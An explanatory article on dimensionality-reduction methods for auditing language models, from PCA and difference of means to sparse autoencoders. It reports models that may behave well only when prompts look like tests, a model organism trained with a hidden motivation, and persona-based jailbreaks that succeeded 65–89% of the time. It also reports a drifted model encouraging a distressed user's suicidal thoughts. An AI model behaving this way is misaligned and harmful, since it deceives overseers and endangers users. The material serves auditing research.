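# Dimensionality reduction for auditing large AI models: the methods and what they reveal about behaviour

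## What is being summarised and what an auditor wants to know

Dimensionality reduction methods replace many numbers per item with a few, or with a short description, while keeping what matters for a stated purpose. They are common in fields such as speech recognition and bioinformatics, where each observation has more measurements than a person can inspect. Auditors, who examine AI models to find out whether they are safe, fair or honest, face the same difficulty with large models. A language model computes thousands of numbers for every word it processes, and one round of testing can produce more text than a team could read.

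An auditor wants to answer questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it treats two groups of people differently, whether it lies, and whether it behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test. Getting from recorded numbers to an answer takes several steps, and the auditor's choices at each step can change the result.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and each of the model's layers revises that list in turn. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a list of 4,096 numbers fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most methods in this field work with distances and directions in such a space.

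The usual place to record activations is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer that computes F changes the stream from x to x + F(x). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory, because layers add to it and do not overwrite it. A single recording halfway through the layers therefore holds most of what the earlier layers have added.

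Each number in the list means little by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. Any meaning lies in directions, which are weighted combinations of many numbers, so an auditor learns little from reading the columns one at a time.

Recording a model's activations produces a lot of data. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics in Low-Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) examined eleven open models, whose activations range in length from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 5,120 in Mistral Small 3. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 61 layers, and its residual stream consists of four parallel streams, each 7,168 numbers wide. Recording all four streams once per layer produces about 1.75 million numbers for each token, or about 870 million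 for a 500-token answer.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream. An auditor of a model with parallel streams also has to decide whether to record one stream, all of them side by side, or some combination.

### Two kinds of table

For any model, the recordings form a table in which each row is one text or one response and each column is one of the numbers in the activation. Saglam and colleagues built theirs from the abstracts of scientific papers, up to 20,000 per subject, and recorded each model's activation just before it generated its first token. The resulting table has thousands of rows and columns, and the methods differ in how they shrink it.

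An auditor can also build a table from what the model writes. One way is to use a separate, often much smaller, model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. ("Embedding" also means the vector that a language model assigns to a token before its first layer.) Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, embedded 15,000 user messages to find out which kinds came before unusual behaviour.

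Test scores make another output table, with one row per model and one column per test. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) used scores from 77 models, and the research group Epoch AI did something similar with newer tests in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Such a table can be used to compare models, but it contains nothing about what happened inside them.

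The auditor's access determines which table is possible. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as covering the full activations, the weights and the architecture. Grey-box access lies between the two and, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), includes limited views of internal states. Outside auditors have often had only black-box access, although a few evaluators embedded in the companies now see much more.

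The benefit of more access depends on the audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) gave simulated auditors a model's output first, then its logits (the raw scores behind the output), then its hidden layers one by one, starting from the output end. More queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a gap in treatment between two groups, but access was decisive for catching a developer who substitutes one response for another. When the auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, most of the improvement came from the first hidden layer they saw, and deeper layers added little. The group-gap and substitution results come from small classifiers that the researchers trained, so they may not carry over to large models.

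### Choices made before any method runs

The choice of prompts matters most, because a method can only find variation that the prompts produce. Suppose a model computed just three numbers per response: one that rises with medical topics, one with formal language, and one when the prompt looks like a test. A method could find the third only if some prompts looked more like tests than others.

| Prompt | Medical topic | Formality | Looks like a test |
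|---|---|---|---|
| Casual cooking question | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal cooking question | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Casual medical question | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Formal medical question | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Casual medical question, staged as a test | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Formal cooking question, staged as a test | 1 | 4 | 9 |

An auditor who uses only the four ordinary prompts gets the same value, 2, in every row of the last column, so no method can discover from this data that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The medical column then accounts for about 74% of the total variance (the usual measure of spread). If the auditor adds the two staged prompts, the last column accounts for 56% and becomes the main direction of variation, even though the model has not changed. In a real model no column has such a clear meaning, but the choice of prompts affects directions in the same way.

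Published studies have found different main axes by using different sets of roles. Lu and colleagues asked three open models to play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and found that the main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to ones resembling the models' default assistant. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) used social roles ordered by scale, from micro to macro, and found a different axis. The cosine between the two axes (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was only 0.23 in one model and 0.35 in another. Neither study establishes a model's main direction in general. When Lu and colleagues applied their character-based axes to 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, the axes accounted for between 19% and 34% of the variance, depending on the model.

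Score tables have the same limitation. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) states formally that an ability cannot show up as a dimension of the scores if no test probes it or if the models hardly differ on it.

An auditor also has to choose which layer to record. Lu and colleagues mostly used the middle one, a common choice because early layers are still close to the individual words and the last ones prepare the next token. But the best layer depends on the question. Saglam and colleagues found that subjects such as physics and mathematics became easier to tell apart towards the final layers in most of their models, with the Gemma models as an exception. Each layer also has several places to record. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) uses six, two in the residual stream and four at the outputs of the layer's separate components.

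The auditor also has to decide which tokens to keep. A response of 500 tokens gives 500 activations per layer, but a table with one row per response needs just one. Some researchers take the activation at a single position, while others, including Lu and colleagues, average over the whole response. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) report a preliminary comparison on a small open model, using sparse autoencoders (which list the features present in an activation). In one example, the model answered a number puzzle wrongly. The features from single tokens mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged activations concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles.

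However, a judge model was worse at picking a particular turn of conversation out of ten from averaged features (74% correct) than from single-token features (95%). In 77% of comparisons, the judge found the averaged list the more complete description of the turn. Averages therefore seem better for studying how a model behaved over a whole response, and single tokens for studying a particular moment. Averaging can also save compute. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained its describing models on averaged activations partly to cover long transcripts more efficiently.

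The last choice is whether to centre or rescale the table. Centring subtracts each column's average, so that only differences between rows remain. Rescaling to unit length makes all rows equally long, so that only their directions count. Either can determine the result. Ning and colleagues found that activations at the first position of a text are far longer than the rest, and a few such outliers can hide the structure among the other points. They rescaled some of their data for this reason, but did not centre it because they wanted to keep the position of the origin. Running the analysis both ways is a sensible precaution. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) did this, and also checked whether the main direction was tracking the length of the activations.

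### What the methods return

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few perpendicular axes along which the rows vary most, and gives each row a position on each axis. The auditor then has to work out what each axis means, usually by reading the texts at either end.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of learned directions, known as features, which researchers label by looking at the inputs that activate them. It reduces how many features are active at once, not the number of dimensions. The SAE in *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* turns an activation of 2,560 numbers into 16,384 feature values, but nearly all of them are zero for any given token, and the auditor reads the few that are not.

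A natural language autoencoder (NLA), introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in a paragraph of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Plain English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to label the components afterwards (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The output is therefore easy to read, but a reader can also easily believe it when it is wrong.

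t-SNE and UMAP return a picture, a map in two or three dimensions on which points that were near neighbours stay close. Maps are useful for noticing groups that nobody thought to look for. They are weak evidence about anything else, and Saglam and colleagues left them out of their paper because they often distort the geometry.

### Describing, predicting and finding causes

An auditor may claim that a summary describes the data at hand, predicts behaviour on new data, or identifies a cause of the behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence.

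A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples, such as honest replies and lies. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example with a model of three neurons. If the activations for texts about cats average [0.8, 0, 0.35], that list is a "cat direction", and a new activation pointing roughly the same way probably has to do with cats. Unlike PCA, a probe finds only what its maker set out to find, and it may miss cases unlike its training examples. A probe can also succeed too easily, because a straight boundary can separate almost any two groups when there are fewer texts than columns. Saglam and colleagues therefore dropped subjects with fewer than 4,000 abstracts.

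Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to test whether that direction changes behaviour. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) did this for 53 character traits, adding each trait's direction to the residual stream at strengths from 0 (the baseline) to 2.5.

The character study by Lu and colleagues contains all three kinds of claim. Its finding that the characters vary mainly in how much they resemble the default assistant describes the recorded responses, and is true of them whether or not it matters elsewhere. To test prediction, the researchers measured a model's position on this axis in the first turn of a conversation, then asked it a harmful question in the second. The further the model was from the assistant, the more harmful its answer tended to be, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. This moderate correlation leaves most of the variation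 unexplained. For example, the angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers tested the causal claim by steering the models' activations. Prompts that told the models to adopt a harmful persona succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, and pushing the activations towards the assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful responses. This is much better evidence of a cause than the correlation. However, very strong steering away from the assistant end also degraded the models' output, so changes seen at those strengths may reflect general damage.

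An accurate description of a model's internal activity can still fail to show what causes its behaviour. Peng and colleagues trained a model with four residual streams and found pairs of streams with very similar contents. When they deleted both streams in a pair, restoring one recovered 82% of the lost predictions on average, while restoring the other recovered 67%. A summary based on similarity would have treated the two streams as interchangeable.

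*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws a similar distinction for output tables, between studies that reduce test scores to explain them by finding the abilities behind them and studies that do so mainly to predict scores on other tests. The calculations are very similar, so an auditor cannot tell from the method alone which claim a result supports.

Nobody knows what an audit of an ordinary model should find, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, and check whether an audit method finds it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used simple ones that hint at a secret word but never say it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a more elaborate one, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd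 habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor has to name the motivation, not just list the habits. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets its results cautiously, since a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

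## Finding the main directions of variation with principal component analysis

Karl Pearson described principal component analysis (PCA) in 1901, and Harold Hotelling developed it further in 1933. PCA needs no labelled examples, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as fast, stable and scalable, so an auditor can run it on a large table of activations before knowing what to look for. Its weakness is that it ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and the behaviour under investigation may account for very little of that variation.

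### The calculation

PCA starts from a table of activations. The auditor centres each column so that its average is zero, then computes the covariance matrix, a square table with an entry for every pair of columns. The diagonal entries are the columns' variances. Each remaining entry is a covariance, the average product of two centred columns, which is positive when the two tend to rise and fall together.

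Suppose each response has only two numbers, and their covariance matrix C has rows (5, 2) and (2, 2). The first number has a variance of 5, the second has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 2. The variance of the data along a vector w of length 1 is wᵀCw. PCA finds the w that maximizes this variance.

The direction of greatest variance is always an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which is a direction that the matrix scales but does not turn. Multiplying the matrix by (2, 1) gives (12, 6), which is six times (2, 1), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 6. Multiplying the matrix by (1, -2) gives (1, -2) again, so the second eigenvector has eigenvalue 1. The eigenvalues are the variances along the two directions, and they add up to 7, as do the original variances of 5 and 2. The first component therefore keeps 6/7 of the variance, or 86%.

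The last step is to project each row onto the components. A response with centred values (3, 1) is at (3×2 + 1×1)/√5, or about 3.13, on the first component, where dividing by √5 gives the direction a length of 1. On the second component, it is at (3×1 - 1×2)/√5, or about 0.45. An auditor who keeps only the first component describes this response with one number, about 3.13, instead of two.

The steps are the same for real activations, but software usually uses singular value decomposition, which finds the same directions without building the covariance matrix. That matrix would have about 21 million entries for activations of 4,608 numbers. A table with n rows has at most n - 1 components, however many columns it has. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since (-2, -1) describes the same line as (2, 1), so researchers have to choose which end to call positive.

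Now suppose that half the responses in the example are honest and half are lies, and that the averages of the two groups differ by (0.5, -1). Along the first component the difference is (0.5×2 - 1×1)/√5 = 0, so if the groups are otherwise alike, this component can't separate them any better than chance. The whole difference lies along the second component, where the averages are 1.12 apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold on the second component would sort 75% of the responses correctly. An auditor who kept only the first component would therefore keep 86% of the variance but lose the difference between honest responses and lies.

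High explained variance therefore does not mean that a summary has kept the behaviour of interest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, but the properties a model represents often overlap. If formal responses also tend to be about medicine, the directions for formality and medicine may lie at an angle of 60 degrees, and PCA cannot return both.

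### The Assistant Axis

The character study by Lu and colleagues shows how much work comes before and after the PCA. The three models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the 275 roles, another model wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave). The researchers combined these with 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 responses per role.

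A judge model then separated the responses in which the model fully played the role from those in which it still called itself an AI, and the researchers discarded the rest. They averaged each role's activations within each category, so one role could produce two rows. The final tables had between 377 and 463 rows, depending on the model.

PCA needed 4 components to explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for activations with thousands of columns, partly because every row is an average over largely the same questions, which cancels much of the variation that comes from the questions. The components explained a much smaller share of the variance in ordinary chats (19.4% to 33.6%), where the researchers think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of each response.

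Only the first component was similar enough across all three models to support a general claim about them. The roles' positions on it had a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models. The second component was also similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), where it ran from collective beings such as swarms and hives to individuals such as teenagers. Gemma's second component ran from informal roles to systematic ones, and its correlation with the other two was below 0.61. For the third component, the correlation between Qwen and Llama fell to 0.56, and neither model's component had much in common with Gemma's.

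Lu and colleagues interpreted the first component as similarity to the models' default assistant. To check this, they projected the default assistant's activations onto the top ten components. On the first component, the assistant was 3% of the full range from one end. On the other nine, it was nearer the middle, 27% to 50% of the range from the nearest end. When they repeated the study with 240 character traits instead of roles, the first component again had assistant-like traits such as "methodical" and "calm" at one end and traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" at the other.

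The axis may form before a model is trained as an assistant. When the researchers repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma, which has had no such training, the first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the finished model. However, the base model was processing responses that the finished model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text.

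For the rest of the study, the researchers replaced the first component with a difference of means, which was the average activation for the default assistant minus the average activation for all the fully played roles. They call this difference the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

### Drift and steering along the axis

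Researchers can use an axis like this to track a model's position during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play users who wanted help with code or writing, talked about emotional problems, or discussed the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject. The target models mostly stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing, but moved away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations.

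The latest user message had the most influence on where a response fell on the axis. Embeddings of the messages predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in this position, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous response. So a model probably drifts largely because the user's messages change. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker who traded on inside information, and its position on the axis dropped. It rose again as the user asked for ordinary explanations. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

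Models may be less stable when coding than these short chats suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long agentic coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mainly in behaviour related to identity and tone.

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects behaviour using 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models normally still identified themselves as AI systems when playing these roles. Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to take on a new identity. When told to be a debugger and asked its name, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but with steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

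Constant steering can also damage a model's abilities, so the researchers developed a milder method called activation capping. It changes an activation h only when its position on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h - v · min(⟨h, v⟩ - τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h on the axis. If the position is above τ, the last term is zero and h stays the same. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their recorded responses and applied the cap to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama.

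Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% (roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the work) without lowering performance on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings by comparing results on these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. They also replayed a conversation in which Llama had drifted and encouraged a distressed user's thoughts of suicide. With capping, the model recognised the distress and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

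A steering result still needs a control, because adding any direction that points partly along an axis will move activations along that axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used a similar difference-of-means axis to study which features push a model towards other personas. It also tested random features to estimate how large a shift this overlap alone would produce.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used PCA on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get one vector per emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, averaged the results over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average over all emotions.

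The researchers first used PCA to reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion on the emotion vectors. They ran it on emotionally neutral text, found enough components to explain half of the variance, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. The main findings also held without this step.

The researchers then ran PCA on the 171 cleaned emotion vectors. The first component explained about 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which psychologists call valence. The second explained about 15% and separated calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones, which they call arousal. For 45 of the emotions, the researchers could compare these positions with human ratings from an earlier study. The correlation was 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The arrangement of the emotions was also fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late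 ones.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model would produce a similar arrangement, and treat the result as a check that their vectors make sense. They tested for causal effects by steering with individual emotion vectors. Adding the "blissful" vector to the tokens describing an activity raised Claude's preference for that activity by 212 points on average on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303 points. These experiments are evidence about the emotion vectors, but only indirect evidence about the two components.

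Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the PCA on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using new stories generated by Claude. The first two components explained 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance and had correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 with the human ratings. To check whether chance could explain these correlations, Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as either one.

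Much of the structure was already present in the vectors that Gemma assigns to tokens before its first layer. In those vectors, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. Part of the valence axis therefore comes from the words alone, so an auditor who finds such an axis can't conclude from it alone that the model has worked out how someone feels.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) also found valence to be the more reliable dimension. It compared 21 sets of emotion vectors from different models and source materials. The first component correlated above 0.8 with at least one set of human valence ratings in 14 of them, but the second component reached that level for arousal in only four. However, each set contained just six emotions, few enough for a strong correlation to arise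 by chance.

### Difference of means and representation engineering

PCA was exploratory in these studies, but researchers have also used it to find the direction for one chosen behaviour. An influential example is representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to read and control high-level concepts in a model's activations.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes how to use principal component analysis to find a direction for a behaviour. The researcher collects pairs of responses, one showing the behaviour and one not, and subtracts the model's activation for the second from its activation for the first. The researcher then uses the first principal component of these differences as the direction.

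PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which may not be the direction they share. Suppose every pair differs by the same vector. Centring then turns every difference into zero, so there is no first component, even though the average of the differences would recover that vector. Some versions avoid this extreme case by pairing the activations at random, so that the differences point both ways. Even then, the first component captures the behaviour only if the behaviour varies more than everything else in the data.

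Im and Li prove that the average difference is the constant shift that minimises the mean squared distance between the shifted negative activations and their positive partners. This does not guarantee the largest change in behaviour, so they also tested the methods by steering Llama-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours.

Difference of means did better than both PCA methods on all seven. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), 90% of the steered model's answers matched the target with difference of means, against 68% with the representation engineering method. The gap was similar for refusal (90% against 64%) but much smaller for wealth-seeking (62% against 56%). When Im and Li plotted the corrigibility activations, the two groups differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the PCA direction, as in the example with honest replies and lies.

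Lu and colleagues found a smaller gap, because their first component and their difference of means were similar. Both directions detected drift and had similar effects when used for steering. In Qwen, strong steering produced nonsense less often along the first component than along the difference of means. But capping along the first component was less effective against harmful responses in both Qwen and Llama. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles, and the default assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means, since the first component may mean something else in another model.

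Difference of means requires the auditor to know which two groups to compare, and the direction it finds will include anything else that differs between them, such as topic or length. PCA and difference of means therefore work well in sequence. Lu and colleagues used PCA to discover that resemblance to the assistant mattered, then used difference of means to build a more dependable measure of it.

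### Comparisons with other methods

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared PCA with other methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first test, each method had to detect whether a passage contained a concept. Its score was the probability that it ranked a passage with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. In the second, each method had to steer a model into including the concept in its answers. A judge model rated whether each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and these ratings were combined into a score from 0 to 2.

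| Method | Detection (chance = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Representation engineering | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA had the lowest detection score of these methods, and only the linear probe was worse at steering. Its task was hard because Wu and colleagues ran it only on passages that contained the concept, so there was little reason to expect the concept to be the main source of variation. Using all the passages made no significant difference. The researchers call its better-than-chance result impressive for a method without labels.

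Much of the gap between methods comes from whether they use labels. The sparse autoencoder's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when labelled examples were used to choose the feature. The table also shows that detection and steering are separate abilities, since the linear probe was among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering.

The detection results may not carry over to an audit for honesty or fairness. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so many of the concepts must have been detectable from vocabulary alone. The concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features, which often describe particular words rather than broader ideas. Rare behaviours are also harder to find. PCA and representation engineering became substantially less accurate when only about 1% of the passages contained the concept.

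Later work has changed parts of this ranking. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), PCA was one of the two strongest baselines on AxBench, raising the steering score over an unsteered model by an average of 193% across three models. The paper's new method raised it by 404%, though its lead shrank when the researchers required better fluency and instruction-following. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering.

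Prompting is no longer the best method in every comparison either. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a steering method to imitate the effects of a prompt, and it beat prompting on one layer of each Gemma model, though on the smaller model the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. None of these results makes PCA the best choice when an auditor already has labelled examples of a behaviour.

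### How the components can mislead

A few extremely large values can dominate the first component. Many language models produce such values, called massive activations, in a few columns at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that the first component accounted for between 70% of the variance (in Gemma 2 9B) and 99.9% (in Qwen 2.5 7B).

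A few very large values can dominate the first component. For example, a table might have 4,096 columns, all but one with a variance of 1. The last column is 0 for 99% of tokens and 1,000 for the other 1%, so its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900, which is 71% of the table's total. The first component would then mostly separate the tokens with the huge value from the rest, and an auditor could easily mistake its large share of the variance for a sign that the model's activity is simple.

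Leaving out the first token sometimes stops a single component from dominating the variance. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the first component's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that models with massive activations in the middle layers needed only one or two components there to explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while models without them needed hundreds.

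An auditor should look at the largest values in each column before interpreting a component. If a few columns dominate, the auditor can remove the first component and study the rest, or divide each column by its standard deviation, although dividing also magnifies columns that contain mostly noise. Averages over whole responses are probably less affected, because centring removes any large value that is the same in every row.

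When two components have nearly equal eigenvalues, a small change in the data can rotate them by a large angle. In the worked example, where the eigenvalues were 6 and 1, increasing the covariance from 2 to 2.1 turns the first component by less than one degree. If the two columns instead had variances of 2.1 and 2.0 and a covariance of zero, increasing the covariance by the same 0.1 would turn the first component by about 32 degrees.

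This happened with the emotion vectors. In Gemma, the second and third components explained 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. When Hollowell recomputed the PCA using only the 45 emotions with human ratings, arousal no longer lined up with the second component. Hollowell therefore did not count the arousal result as replicated. Sofroniew and colleagues had also found arousal in a mixture of the second and third components, depending on the layer. In such cases the plane containing both components may be stable even though neither axis is, so it is safer to report the plane. An auditor can test this by repeating the PCA on random halves of the data. (A component can also be stable and still be too small to distinguish from noise, which needs a separate test.)

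Data that change gradually can produce smooth curves with no special meaning. Suppose an auditor records a model's activations at each turn of a long conversation, and each activation equals the previous one plus a random step. In a space with very many dimensions, the first component of this random walk explains about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. Over time, positions on the first component follow half a cosine wave and those on the second follow a full one, so plotting one against the other produces an arch.

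Random steps produced this arch, although it can look like a conversation that moves into a new state and then partly returns. A safer approach is to define the axis on other data and then project the conversation onto it. Lu and colleagues measured drift this way, using an axis derived from the role-playing responses. Comparing many separate conversations also helps, since random steps would not take them all in the same direction.

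The names of components can also mislead. Lu and colleagues chose theirs by looking at the roles at either end, and their table marks the names for the third component, such as "solitary" to "relational" in Gemma, with question marks. They say that steering experiments and quantitative tests would be needed to understand the components beyond the first. A name is more convincing if we can use it to predict correctly where new items will fall, as was the case for the first component and the default assistant.

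Even a well-tested name can lead to a wrong conclusion about the model. Hollowell found that 93 of the 171 emotions were on the negative half of Gemma's valence axis, but this tilt came from the researchers' choice of words rather than a negative bias in the model. Hollowell checked this against a larger set of human ratings, which covered 161 of the words. Based on those ratings alone, 101 of the 161 should have been on the negative side, but only 88 were.

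## Breaking activations into features with sparse autoencoders

PCA's components must be perpendicular, so there cannot be more of them than an activation has dimensions. Language models seem to represent many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, each property has its own direction and the directions overlap, which causes little interference as long as few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover these directions as the entries of a large dictionary.

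The best-known early dictionary came from Anthropic, which in 2024 reported millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) recounts that amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model mention the bridge even where it was irrelevant. Anthropic acknowledged at the time that mapping a model's representations did not explain all its computations or, by itself, make the model safer.

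### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form of an SAE. An encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature values f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

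x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually with a length of 1, and x̂ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise this loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x - x̂‖² + α Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant α times the sum of the feature values. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild activations well by using hundreds of features at once, which would be as hard for the auditor to interpret as the original numbers.

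Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary with one feature along each axis represents it with the values 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one value. The encoder computes 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0, and the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). Both reconstructions are perfect, but if α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the two axis features and 0.20 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

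This holds only if activations along that direction are common, because the dictionary has a limited number of entries and the loss is an average over the training texts. An SAE trained on web pages may have no entry for something that occurs only in conversations with an assistant.

The penalty also makes feature values too small. For the single feature, the loss is (2.0 - f)² + 0.1f, which is smallest when f is 1.95 rather than the true value of 2.0. In this simple case the penalty lowers any feature's value by up to 0.05, so a feature with a true value of 0.04 drops to zero. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

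Researchers often report how much of the variance an SAE's reconstructions explain, but a few huge values can inflate this figure, as they can with PCA. A more demanding test is to replace the real activations with the reconstructions while the model runs and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text.

### Labelling, ranking and testing features

An auditor first needs an SAE for the right model and layer. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists ready-made SAEs for open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. For a closed model, the developer has to supply an SAE or give the auditor enough access to train one. Training takes a lot of data. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with 512,000 features for GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens of text, then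 on 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

The next step is to label the features, usually by collecting the texts on which each feature is most active and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. These texts contain a lot of irrelevant material, so some researchers delete tokens for as long as the feature keeps at least half its original value. Researchers can also label a feature by its likely effect on the output, by finding the words in the model's vocabulary whose vectors are closest to the feature's direction. According to Shu and colleagues, recent work suggests these output-based labels are more useful for controlling what a model writes.

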